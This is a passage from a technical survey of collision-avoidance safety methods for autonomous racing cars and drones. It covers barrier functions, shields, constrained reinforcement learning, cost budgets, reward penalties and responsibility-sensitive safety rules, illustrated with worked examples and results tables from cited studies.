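Here xₖ is the state at step k, and the *decay parameter* λ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of b that the vehicle may lose in one step. If b starts at 10, the vehicle may reduce it to 9.5 in one step with λ = 0.05, or to 5 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, the vehicle may reach the edge of the set in one step. The condition applies only at the steps, so the time between them needs a separate margin.

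Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, tested how λ affects simulated races. Their barrier function is negative inside an ellipse around each rival, and the ellipse is longer when the car is closing in faster. One program chooses the side to pass on, and a second plans the motion a short way ahead, applying the barrier condition at every planned step.

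They raced with six fixed values of λ on four tracks, with 25 runs of 200 seconds per track. A run succeeded if the car neither collided nor left the track. They also trained a policy that chose λ during the race but did not directly control the steering or throttle.

| Decay parameter λ | Successful runs out of 100 | Overtakes per minute at Laguna Seca |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 53 | 2.4 |
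| 0.30 | 58 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 0.70 | 57 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 5.1 |
| Chosen by the policy | 67 | 2.9 |

At Laguna Seca, the car overtook more than four times as often per minute with the boldest setting as with the most cautious one, but succeeded in only 12% of its runs. With the most cautious setting it never succeeded, even though a small λ ought to keep it further from its rivals. This is probably because a very strict barrier condition conflicts more often with the need to stay on the track and within the car's grip. When the planner cannot satisfy every constraint, it may violate some of them for a penalty. As Jardali and colleagues point out, the set is guaranteed to be invariant only if the planner never does this.

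The best fixed value varied by track, from 0.15 at Laguna Seca to 0.70 at Indianapolis. The trained policy mostly chose values of 0.7 to 0.8 and tended to go lower when rivals were close. It had the best overall result despite training only at Laguna Seca. However, its lead of 67 to 58 could be due to chance, and in a separate test at Laguna Seca it succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 60% for a fixed value of 0.5. The evidence that both extremes fail is much stronger.

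### Labels based on avoidability

A program can also learn a barrier function from examples of safe and unsafe states. If the examples are labeled by geometry, with every state outside an obstacle counted as safe, the learned function is little more than a smoothed map of the obstacles. It then classifies the drone 2 m from the pole as safe.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage et al., 2026) instead labels states by whether a collision can still be avoided. From each state, a program simulates 22 emergency manoeuvres for 1.5 seconds each. These combine different levels of braking and steering, and four are swerves at full throttle. The program finds the smallest clearance during each manoeuvre and bases the label on the largest of these 22 values. The label is thus an estimate of the Hamilton-Jacobi value, which considers all possible manoeuvres.

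Testing only a few manoeuvres can make the program label a safe state as unsafe, but not an unsafe state as safe, provided the model of the car is right. With a single manoeuvre, the program relabelled 6.53% of the geometrically safe states as unsafe. With 18 manoeuvres the figure was 2.61%, and adding more made almost no difference. Extending the simulations beyond half a second didn't change the labels, because the car had come to rest by then.

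The share of relabelled states was 0.34% at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% at speeds above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the learned unsafe region extended about 1.5 m from the obstacle along the direction of approach.

Vamsi and colleagues then raced a simulated car with the dimensions and dynamics of an F1TENTH car along a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. The car model includes tyres with limited grip, and steering and a motor that take time to respond. A planner proposed commands, and a filter used the learned barrier functions to correct them. The filter sets how fast the steering and acceleration change and adds up these changes to get the commands, which is the "integral" in the study's title. It can therefore stay strictly within the actuators' limits, but it can relax the barrier conditions, with a penalty, if it can't satisfy them all.

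They tested 200 obstacle layouts that they had not used for tuning. At 4.0 m/s, the runs ended as follows:

| Method | Success | Collided or left the track | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Planner with filter based on a simpler car model | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |

The learned filter eliminated all 12 unsafe runs. This is strong evidence of an improvement, although with no failures in 200 runs the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The number of successful runs barely changed, but there were 11 more stalls. The filter mostly replaced crashes with cars that stopped in front of an obstacle, which satisfied "never collide" but did not finish.

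The races don't show how much of the improvement came from the labels, because Vamsi and colleagues varied the safety margin, the strictness of the barrier condition and a limit on tyre grip, but kept the avoidability labels throughout. A race against an otherwise identical filter trained on geometric labels would test the labels' effect more directly.

The method also fails at 6 m/s. At that speed the front tyres have no grip to spare, so turning the wheel further doesn't turn the car more. The filter looks only one step ahead and treats the effect of steering as the reverse of what it is, so it steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues say fixing this would require a filter that plans further ahead. They have not tried the method on a physical car.

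### Filters that use range readings

Another kind of filter works directly on laser scanner readings. It applies the barrier condition to each beam and limits how fast the measured range may shrink as it approaches a minimum. The filter needs no map or list of obstacles, but it guarantees less than a filter given the full state.

One reason is that a scanner can miss an object. The networks of Ivanov and colleagues used as few as 21 beams. If these are spread evenly over 270 degrees, they are 13.5 degrees apart, and a pole 10 cm wide can go undetected between two of them until the car is 0.42 m away. A car at 2.4 m/s covers that distance in 0.18 seconds. A full scan of 1,081 beams would detect the same pole from about 23 m, if it is within the scanner's range and nothing blocks the view.

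A beam's range can also drop from 8 m to 1 m between two scans when the car passes the end of a wall and a rival appears from behind it. The barrier condition relies on b changing gradually, and after such a jump there may be no command that satisfies it. A single scan also doesn't show whether a surface is moving or how fast the car is going. The filter can get the car's speed from another sensor and estimate a surface's motion from several scans. Even then, it can guarantee at most that the car won't hit the surfaces now in view, and only if the readings are correct and those surfaces move no faster than the designer assumed.

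### REVEL's proof and shield

The filters of Chen and Vamsi and their colleagues rely on learned approximations. An earlier approach keeps the neural network but surrounds it with parts simple enough to prove safe. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) built REVEL, a four-component system that keeps an agent safe even while it is learning.

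The first is the unsafe set, and the second is a *worst-case model*, which gives all the states that could follow a given state and command. Anderson and colleagues wrote these models by hand, replacing curved functions with upper and lower bounds made of straight lines.

The third component is an *inductive invariant*, an invariant set that a program can verify one step at a time. It must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. When the agent follows a chosen safe policy from any state in the set, every next state that the worst-case model allows must also be in the set. If these conditions hold, the agent starts in the set and stays there after every step, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

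That safe policy is the fourth component, the *shield*. At each step, the neural network proposes a command. If every state that could result is in the invariant, the agent executes it. Otherwise, the agent uses the shield's command.

Suppose the drone is flying at a wide wall. The system checks commands every 0.1 seconds, and the shield brakes fully when it intervenes. The drone has 12 m of clearance at 20 m/s, and the network's command would keep it at that speed. Without wind, it would have 10 m of clearance at the next check, exactly its stopping distance, so the command is allowed. If the worst-case model includes wind that can push the drone towards the wall at up to 1 m/s², full braking may slow it at only 19 m/s² instead of 20. At the next check, the drone could be flying at 20.1 m/s with just under 10 m of clearance and might need 10.6 m to stop, so the shield has to step in one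 check earlier.

REVEL doesn't have to prove anything about the neural network, since every command passes through the check. This saves a lot of time, because according to Anderson and colleagues, the best verification tools at the time could not verify any of their networks within half an hour. The shield is a simpler policy made of linear pieces, and REVEL proves it safe by enclosing the reachable states in boxes.

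A fixed shield can limit a learning agent, so REVEL also improves the shield during training. It starts with a safe policy written by hand and trains a network to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then improves the network, and REVEL searches for a new shield that behaves more like the network and is still provably safe. Anderson and colleagues repeated this five times during each training run.

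One of the ten problems used to test REVEL is called "car-racing", although it involves no track or rivals. A robot moves in a plane, passes an obstacle to reach a goal and returns on the obstacle's other side. During training, DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, broke the safety rule an average of 4,956.2 times per run, even though its reward included a penalty for violations. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected total of a penalty, broke it 22.4 times. REVEL's proof rules out violations for a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant, provided that the worst-case model is correct.

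On this problem, the proof took up most of REVEL's training time. REVEL spent 15,892 seconds updating the shield, 78.5% of the total, and 4,361 seconds updating the network. The safe agent still earned considerably more reward than the one trained with DDPG.

### SPICE and the five-step horizon

REVEL depends on a model written by hand. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) replaces it with a model learned from data. The paper's system, SPICE, approximates the learned model near the current state with linear equations and an error bound. It then works backwards from the rule that the next five states must be safe to derive a condition on the next five commands. The least restrictive such condition is called a *weakest precondition*. SPICE considers only commands that can be followed by four more so that all five meet the condition, and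 picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

They illustrate this with a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. Its speed is 0.9, each step lasts 0.1, and noise can add 0.01 to the speed at each step. The car is sure to stay within the limit for the next two steps if the first acceleration is at most 0.9 and the two accelerations add up to at most 0.8. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 and the car can't brake, SPICE reduces the acceleration to 0.8. If the car could brake at the second step, a first acceleration of 0.9 would be safe.

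On "car-racing", SPICE had 1,169 violations during training, compared with 2,047 for CPO and 1,047 for a method with a learned safety critic. SPICE did better on another obstacle course, where it had 2 violations, CPO had 708 and the critic method had 124. Across all ten problems, SPICE averaged 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the critic method. These counts aren't comparable with those from the REVEL study, which used a different implementation of CPO with a stricter tolerance and a different training schedule. These differences may explain why CPO had only 22.4 violations in that study on nominally the same car-racing problem.

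SPICE has no invariant, so it can steer an agent into an inevitable collision state. Suppose the drone flies at a wide wall at 20 m/s with 10.1 m of clearance, and SPICE looks ahead five steps of 0.1 seconds. The policy proposes to keep this speed for one step. SPICE allows this because the drone would fly only 8.4 m in the half second if it braked during the other four steps. But after the first step, the drone has 8.1 m of clearance left and needs 10 m to stop.

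Looking further ahead would prevent this, but errors in the learned model add up with every step. Anderson and colleagues found that a one-step horizon generally gave poor safety, and very long horizons also led to more violations on several problems. Sometimes the predictions became so uncertain that no sequence of commands appeared safe, and SPICE switched to a simple backup controller. A horizon of five steps worked well on most problems.

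The 2026 filter of Vamsi and colleagues also uses a learned model, but its program simulates each emergency manoeuvre in advance until the car comes to rest. During the race, the filter uses only the resulting barrier functions and takes less than 10 milliseconds per step. REVEL provides a proof but requires a handwritten model, SPICE learns its model but predicts only five steps ahead, and the newer filter accounts for complete manoeuvres but relies on a network to reproduce the results.

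### When the model is wrong

The guarantees these methods give hold only for the models behind them. If the filter assumes the drone can brake at 20 m/s² but it can brake at only 18 m/s², the filter lets it get within 10 m of a wall before braking fully. The drone then hits the wall at 6.3 m/s, even though the proof is correct.

Safety components with the wrong model have done harm in tests, even when the mismatch was only between two simulators. Vamsi and colleagues' comparison filter used a car model that ignores tyre slip, and 70 of its 200 runs at 4.0 m/s were unsafe, compared with 12 for the planner without a filter. Chen and colleagues' fixed controller made the car spin for a similar reason.

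A designer can respond by making more cautious assumptions. If the filter is designed for a drone that brakes at only 18 m/s², it starts to brake 11.1 m from the wall, and a drone that can brake at 20 m/s² stops with 1.1 m to spare. A worst-case model like REVEL's applies this caution systematically, since its guarantee covers every behaviour within the stated limits. Vamsi and colleagues' filter has no such limits, but it tolerated some error. They tested it on 16 layouts with the simulated tyre grip reduced by 15%, and again with a 30% reduction, without retraining. With the 15% reduction, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts and the filtered car on none. With the 30% reduction, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and the filtered car on 1.

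The designer can also test a stated model. A single recorded transition outside the range that a worst-case model allows proves the model wrong, and the designer can find such a transition without crashing anything. Passing this test doesn't prove the model right, however many transitions are checked, especially if none of them comes from the high speeds at which tyres lose their grip. Anderson and colleagues warn that users who specify the environment or the safety rule inadequately could feel falsely secure.

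Widening the limits makes the model more likely to be right but shrinks the set of states that the designer can prove safe. If wind can accelerate the drone by up to 1 m/s², the drone needs 10.5 m to be sure of stopping from 20 m/s. If wind can accelerate it by up to 10 m/s², it needs 20 m. If the limit were 20 m/s², which equals the drone's own maximum acceleration, no distance would be enough to guarantee that it stops before the wall.

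## Collisions as a cost, a probability or a count

A proof that a vehicle never collides needs a model of how it moves. Researchers who train policies by trial and error often have no such model, so they charge the agent for collisions and limit the average charge. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes the simulation loop mathematically. It consists of the states, the commands, the probability of each next state after a given command, and the reward at each step. A CMDP adds a second number at each step, the *cost*, such as 1 while the car touches a wall and 0 otherwise. The agent still has to maximise its expected discounted reward, but it must also keep the expected value of

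c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

at or below a budget C, where c₀, c₁ and so on are the successive costs and γ is the discount factor.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which allows several costs, each with its own limit. A cost need not involve a collision, since some of the simulated robots incur one for touching a pillar and others for entering a marked area or moving fast.

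A budget for a discounted sum is hard to choose by intuition. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) choose a per-step budget, c, and convert it to a discounted budget, C = c/(1 − γ). They allow one unit of cost per 2,000 steps, so c = 0.0005. With γ = 0.99, C would be 0.05. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual steps can exceed it.

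Discounting also gives later collisions less weight. If a designer applied Geles and colleagues' reward discount to costs as well, a collision ten seconds into a flight would count for 0.05% as much as one at the start. Yu and colleagues avoid this in practice by comparing c with the plain average cost over recent driving.

### Four limits on the same collisions

A designer could instead choose one of three other rules:

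- A worst-case ban allows no collision under any permitted starting state and disturbance.
- An episode limit caps the probability that an episode contains any collision.
- A step limit caps the probability of a collision at each step separately.

These rules can give different results for the same policy. Suppose three policies each drive episodes of 1,000 steps, and each step in contact costs 1. Policy A has an independent 0.001 chance of a one-step touch at every step. Policy B has no contact in 99 episodes out of 100, and in the other it scrapes along the wall of one bend for 100 steps. Policy C touches the wall for one step at the same corner in every episode.

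| Policy | Average cost per episode | Episodes with a collision | Highest chance of contact at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| C | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. All three policies meet a budget of 1 for the undiscounted cost, and none meets a worst-case ban. Only B meets an episode limit of 5%, and only A meets a step limit of 0.1%. For 1% of its episodes to have a collision, policy A would need a collision probability of about 0.00001 at each step, a hundredth of its current value.

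A small budget limits the share of episodes that contain a collision. Each such episode has a cost of at least 1, so their share cannot exceed the average undiscounted cost. A budget of 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a collision, but a budget of 1 or more allows a collision in every episode. Yu and colleagues' budget comes to 0.5 per 1,000 steps. A policy could meet it with brief touches in 39% of episodes, if touches are independent, or with one 100-step scrape in every 200 episodes.

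Policy B's single scrape has the same total cost as 100 separate one-step crashes. The total also depends on the number of steps per second, since a two-second scrape has a cost of 20 at ten steps per second and 100 at fifty. To count crashes instead, a designer has to decide when one crash ends and the next begins, for example by treating contacts less than half a second apart as one crash.

A worst-case ban on collisions is impossible to satisfy if the disturbances have no upper bound, because a strong enough gust can always push a drone into a pole. In that case a designer can only require a high probability of success, such as the 99.9% that Ma and colleagues use.

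An objective can also be more cautious than the average without considering only the worst case. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trains a car to maximise its *conditional value at risk*, the average over its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose a fast policy earns 100 points in 99% of episodes and nothing in the 1% in which the car rolls over, while a slow policy always earns 95. The fast policy has the higher overall average, at 99. But rollovers make up a tenth of its worst 10% of episodes, so it averages 90 over those episodes, compared with 95 for the slow policy. If only the worst case counted, the fast policy would score 0 however rare the rollovers were.

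### Crashes in training and crashes afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error may crash thousands of times during training and still end up with a policy that rarely crashes. For its main experiments, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports both the total cost during training divided by the number of steps and the average cost over ten test episodes, during which the networks no longer change.

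If a designer trains and uses a policy only in simulation, crashes by the finished policy matter far more than crashes during training, which use some computing time and require a reset. Training crashes become important when the simulation prepares for learning on a physical vehicle, where each crash may break something. Training crashes can also harm the finished policy, because an agent that keeps crashing at the third bend gets little practice at the fourth.

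RACER's agent uses several networks to predict the range of rewards that could follow a command. In unfamiliar situations their predictions tend to differ, which lowers the worst predicted rewards and leads the agent to avoid those situations. The agent starts with a low speed limit, which rises during training as the predictions at higher speeds become more favourable.

Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with SAC, a standard algorithm that maximises average reward. In their simulator a failure is a rollover, which ends the episode. Over 250,000 training steps on flat ground, the car rolled over 287 times with SAC and 69 times with RACER. On bumpy ground the figures were 363 and 100. The finished RACER policies were also somewhat faster, averaging 6.81 m/s on flat ground compared with 5.87 m/s for SAC. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that rare disasters distort what the networks learn, so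 having fewer of them during training produces a better policy. On a physical tenth-scale car, RACER had 2 failures during training and SAC had 4, too few to confirm the difference.

These totals don't give the rollover rate of the finished policies, since many of the failures may have come early in training. The violation counts for REVEL and SPICE are also training totals. A low total can be misleading if a shield kept it low, because the policy may crash without the shield.

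### What counts as unsafe in tasks with similar names

Three groups of researchers defined "unsafe" differently in Car Racing, a simple OpenAI Gym game with a randomly generated track seen from above. Yu and colleagues made two tasks from it. In SafeRacing, each step off the track adds a cost of 1. In SafeRacingObstacle, hitting an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and driving on the grass adds none. Huang and colleagues add a cost of 1 for each step in which any wheel skids. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues count driving on the grass or kerb, driving over potholes and hitting other cars.

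Huang and colleagues also tested their method, SafeDreamer, on two other driving tasks. In FormulaOne the car must avoid barriers and track fences, and in MetaDrive it incurs a cost for hitting anything or leaving the road. The table lists the main results alongside RACER's.

| Task | Unsafe event | Measure | Comparison method | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRacing | Leaving the track | Combined score (higher is better) | 0.37 | 1.28 |
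| SafeRacingObstacle | Hitting an obstacle | Combined score (higher is better) | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Car Racing, as in Huang and colleagues | Skidding wheels | Average cost per episode | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or fences | Average cost per episode | 56.36 | 0.43 |
| MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | Average cost per episode | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| Off-road driving, flat | Rolling over | Total during training | 287 | 69 |

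These methods should not be ranked by their scores, because the scores measure different things. SafeDreamer's 0.04 means that its car hardly ever skidded, but it does not measure how often the car left the track. A car can skid for a whole lap without leaving the track, and it can also roll onto the grass without skidding. In SafeRacingObstacle, an agent can drive onto the grass to get around an obstacle at no cost, but driving on the grass would count as a violation in SafeRacing.

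The units also differ. Yu and colleagues' target of 0.0005 per step equals 0.5 per 1,000 steps, which is close to the 0.43 in FormulaOne, but their target covers steps off a track or against an obstacle, while the FormulaOne figure covers trouble with barriers and fences. RACER's 69 is a total over a whole training run.

Improvements over the comparison methods are also hard to compare, because those methods differ in how they treat failures. SafeDreamer reduced skidding by a factor of about 14,500 relative to DreamerV3, which maximised reward alone and was not penalised for skidding. RACER reduced rollovers by a factor of only four, but the method it was compared with already lost reward for rolling over. In the two SafeRacing tasks, the comparison method in the table had the same cost budget as the proposed method.

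The effect of safety constraints on reward also varied. SafeDreamer's reward was less than 2% below DreamerV3's when it had to avoid skids, but 21% below when it had to avoid barriers in FormulaOne. In SafeRacing, the constrained agent earned more reward than SAC did without a constraint. Yu and colleagues explain that a car with no constraint on leaving the track easily gets lost, so the constraint also served as a guide.

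Their combined score multiplies the ratio of the target violation rate to the actual rate, capped at 1, by the ratio of the agent's reward to SAC's. More progress can therefore make up for less safety. A policy that breaks the rule twice as often as allowed gets the same score as one that meets the target if it earns twice as much reward.

### When a penalty becomes a price

A collision penalty in the reward also lets an agent trade collisions against other goals. An agent that maximises its total reward will collide whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty subtracts.

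Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent that beat the best lap of more than 130,000 human players in each of three time trials in Gran Turismo 7. Most of its reward came from progress along the track. They added a wall penalty for the same reason as Lee and colleagues, to stop the agent from bouncing off walls. At each step, the penalty is

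10 × (added contact time) × (speed).

Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the penalty is proportional to the distance the agent travels against the wall. If the reward measures progress in metres and speed in metres per second, each metre of contact cancels the reward for 10 m of progress.

With this penalty, the agent still gains from a bounce that saves more than ten times the duration of the contact. At the game's 60 steps a second, the penalty for a one-step touch is equivalent to losing 0.17 seconds. If the touch saves 0.3 seconds in the corner, the agent does better by hitting the wall, leaving aside discounting and the other penalties. A weight of 20 would rule out this bounce but not one that saves 0.4 seconds.

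The formula also sets relative penalties that the designer may not want. Driving with three tyres beyond the track limits is penalised as much per metre as scraping a wall. A car that hits a wall head-on and stops receives almost no wall penalty, because its speed is then close to zero, although it loses the progress it would have made. Raising every weight is risky, because penalties can slow learning, as they did in SkyDreamer.

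### When an early crash pays

Many simulators end the episode at the first collision. This discourages crashes only if the agent would have earned more by driving on.

Suppose a designer who wants fast laps gives a reward of −1 for every step until the episode ends. A clean lap takes 200 steps and earns −200, while driving straight into a wall ends the episode after 10 steps and earns −10. Without discounting, the best policy is to crash as soon as possible. The crash penalty must exceed 190 points to make the clean lap the better choice. Early in training, when the agent still needs 1,000 steps to finish a lap, even a penalty of 500 is too small.

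Ivanov and colleagues' car doesn't have this problem because it earns points for each step without a crash. RACER's car earns reward for speed towards its goal, so it normally loses future reward if it rolls over.

A limit on cost can fail in a similar way. If the first collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, no episode can have a cost above 1, so every policy meets a budget of 1, even one that hits the wall immediately every time. With a budget below 1 and no discounting, the CMDP limit is the same as an episode limit, because the average cost equals the share of episodes with a collision.

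A designer can remove the incentive to crash early by rewarding progress instead of penalizing time. The designer can also penalize a crashed car for all the steps left before the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the crash after 10 steps then earns −1,000, and any completed lap is at least as good. The simulator could also let the car drive on after a collision, as TORCS does, though the designer then needs a penalty for the contact itself.

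### Adjusting prices automatically

In a CMDP, the training program can find the right weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. In the Lagrangian method, the agent maximises r − λc, where λ is the weight on the cost c. After each batch of driving, the program raises λ if the average cost was above the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if the average was under the budget. λ therefore keeps rising for as long as the agent gains by colliding.

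The designer still chooses the budget and what counts as a cost, and the agent can treat the budget as an allowance. If a policy that touches the wall once every 2,000 steps is within the budget and slightly faster than one that never touches it, the faster policy is the better solution to the CMDP. A budget of zero can cause a different problem when a learned model predicts future costs, as in the agents of Huang and colleagues. The model may predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, so every plan could look unsafe. On tasks with camera images, Huang and colleagues found that a budget of 2 per episode reliably led to policies with almost no cost.

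It can also be hard to train a single policy for both speed and safety. SEditor, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses two networks instead. The first proposes a command and is trained only to maximize reward. The second adds a correction, which can be large enough to reverse the command. It is trained to reduce expected future cost, weighted by λ, while giving up as little expected reward as possible. Because its training accounts for future costs, the second network can learn to act before the car reaches a state from which a violation is inevitable.

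The second network is penalised for lost reward rather than for the size of its correction, and this choice matters. In one episode, the car returned to the track with an obstacle ahead. The first network steered left and the second changed this to right, a large correction that gave up no expected reward. When Yu and colleagues penalised large corrections instead, the agent made almost no progress in SafeRacingObstacle. Of the five methods they compared on the racing tasks, only SEditor met the target of one violation per 2,000 steps by the end of training. It comes with no proof of safety, and on their other tasks its violation rate sometimes rose above the target again.

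### Learning the prices from people

Another reply is to let people show what they want instead of writing down weights. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried this in Obstacle Car Racing, their version of the game with potholes and other cars. Their method has four steps:

1. A program learns a simulator from recordings of earlier drives, which should include some failures.
2. A person drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes some mistakes.
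3. The person compares pairs of short clips, chooses the better one and gives the most serious reason, such as a crash with another car, a pothole or grass. The program learns a reward function from the answers.
4. In the game itself, a planner tries out many random sequences of commands in the learned simulator and starts to carry out the one with the highest predicted reward.

Each reason, which the study calls a justification, has a weight between 0.5 and 1, and more serious reasons get weights at least as high as less serious ones. The weight is the probability with which the reward function should predict the person's choice. If the predicted rewards add up to R₀ over the first clip and R₁ over the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^(R₀)/(e^(R₀) + e^(R₁)). To match a weight w, the chosen clip's total reward must therefore exceed the other's by ln(w/(1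 − w)).

The weights thus turn a crash back into a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Suppose avoiding a crash with another car has a weight of 0.95 and an ordinary preference, such as for faster driving, has 0.75. The clip without the crash should then score 2.94 points more than the clip with it, and the faster clip should score 1.10 more than the slower one. The planner adds up rewards, so a plan that crashes but has three such ordinary advantages, worth 3.30 points, could outscore one that avoids the crash. A weight of 1 would require an infinite difference, but a trained network can produce only a finite one.

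Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that reward functions learned in this way put safety ahead of other goals. They argue that a higher weight lies further from 0.5, so while the network is still unsure, a safety answer changes it more than an ordinary answer does. This shows that each safety answer has a stronger effect during training, but it sets no limit on the number of crashes, and many ordinary answers could still outweigh a few about safety. In the version with only one safety reason, two unsafe clips count as equally good, even if the car touches the grass briefly in one and stays on it throughout the other.

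In tests with real users, justifications could make the car significantly safer or improve the kind of safety the user had ranked highest, but they sometimes reduced performance or other kinds of safety. The study measures three kinds of safety separately: the share of steps on grass or kerb, the share of potholes passed that the car drove over, and the share of cars passed that it hit (the crash rate). A policy can have a lower crash rate than another but cause more collisions. For example, a policy that passes 20 cars and hits 5 has a crash rate of 25%, while one that passes 2 and hits 1 has a rate of 50%.

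## Collisions between racers and the question of fault

A rule against any contact makes the agent responsible for collisions that other drivers cause, so no agent can guarantee that it will follow the rule when racing against others.

### Why one agent cannot rule out contact

Suppose the agent's drone and a rival's drone can each accelerate at up to 20 m/s² in any direction, and they will collide if neither accelerates. If the agent swerves and the rival instantly copies its acceleration, their relative velocity doesn't change, so they collide at the same moment as they would have without the swerve. Starting further apart only delays the collision. Real rivals react late and rarely want to crash, but a guarantee against any contact also has to cover rivals that try to crash.

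The Hamilton-Jacobi value can include such a rival through a second minimum:

V(x) = max over the agent's manoeuvres of (min over the rival's manoeuvres and over time of h(x(t))).

If the rival can respond to whatever the agent does, this value is negative for the two drones at any distance.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car in the middle of a busy motorway with others on all sides. Nothing it does can stop them from driving into it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked. A racing car in the middle of a 20-car starting grid is equally unable to prevent others from hitting it.

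A designer therefore has to assume something about the rivals. The most cautious assumption is that they may do anything physically possible, so the agent keeps far enough away wherever it can. A less cautious one is that they follow stated rules. The designer can also make no explicit assumption, train the agent against many different rivals, and hope that later rivals behave similarly.

### A car that brakes suddenly

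*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), the model proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. For two cars driving in the same direction, the first rule requires a gap of at least

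d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a before it responds, and then brakes at b_r or more. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than b_f. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

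Suppose both cars are driving at 50 m/s. The agent needs 0.1 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 5 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 20 m/s².

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s² | 6.3 m |
| 25 m/s² | 18.8 m |
| 40 m/s² | 37.5 m |
| Unlimited | 68.8 m |

The last row covers the most cautious assumption, that a rival hits something and stops dead. An agent that stays 69 m back gets little benefit from the slipstream, the zone of reduced drag close behind another car. *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the slipstream as an important way for cars with identical dynamics to overtake. An agent that assumes the rival brakes at no more than 20 m/s² can follow much more closely, but if the rival brakes at 25 m/s², the agent runs into it with a speed difference of 8.4 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to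 set these limits for roads, and race organisers could do the same for a track.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake after its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that the rule prevents collisions in this direction, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion. The rule also works in traffic, because the car can calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. This would fail if front cars also had to speed up when another car approached from behind, since a car could then have to brake and accelerate at once.

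A policy trained against many rivals learns its following distance from how those rivals braked, rather than from a formula. Lee and colleagues varied the engine power and weight of their agent's rivals by up to 25%, but the same built-in program drove all of them. If that program never brakes hard on a straight, training doesn't teach the agent to leave room for a rival that does.

### Who is to blame

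If a collision happens anyway, responsibility under RSS depends on what each car did after the gap became unsafe. In the formal version in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), a car is responsible if it broke the policy at some time between that moment and the collision. Both cars can be responsible. The paper's theorem that a car following the policy is never responsible comes directly from this definition. Its more substantial result is that there are no collisions if every car follows the policy.

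Fault therefore depends on the history of the race, so a set of forbidden states can't describe it. According to the paper, delays can also cause two cars to register different times for the start of the danger. A simulator avoids this problem because it records every position.

The new requirement should be that no collision happens before a rival first breaks a rule. The formula "if the rivals always follow the rules, the agent never collides" is too weak, because an agent that rams a rival would still pass if the rival broke a rule a minute later. Even with the stronger requirement, a single breach would free the agent from any duty to avoid collisions for the rest of the race, so the designer also needs something like the fifth RSS rule, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can.

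### A late block

Racing drivers may defend their position, so the rules have to distinguish a fair block from a dangerous one. Suppose the agent is driving at 60 m/s behind a rival at 50 m/s and moves to one side to pass, but the rival moves across in front of it. With a response time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 20 m/s², the agent closes 1 m on the rival before it starts braking and another 2.5 m before their speeds match. If the gap is only 3 m, it hits the rival with a speed difference of 4.5 m/s. An agent that always expects the worst avoids this collision, but it also never drives alongside a rival that could push it off the track, so it can hardly ever overtake.

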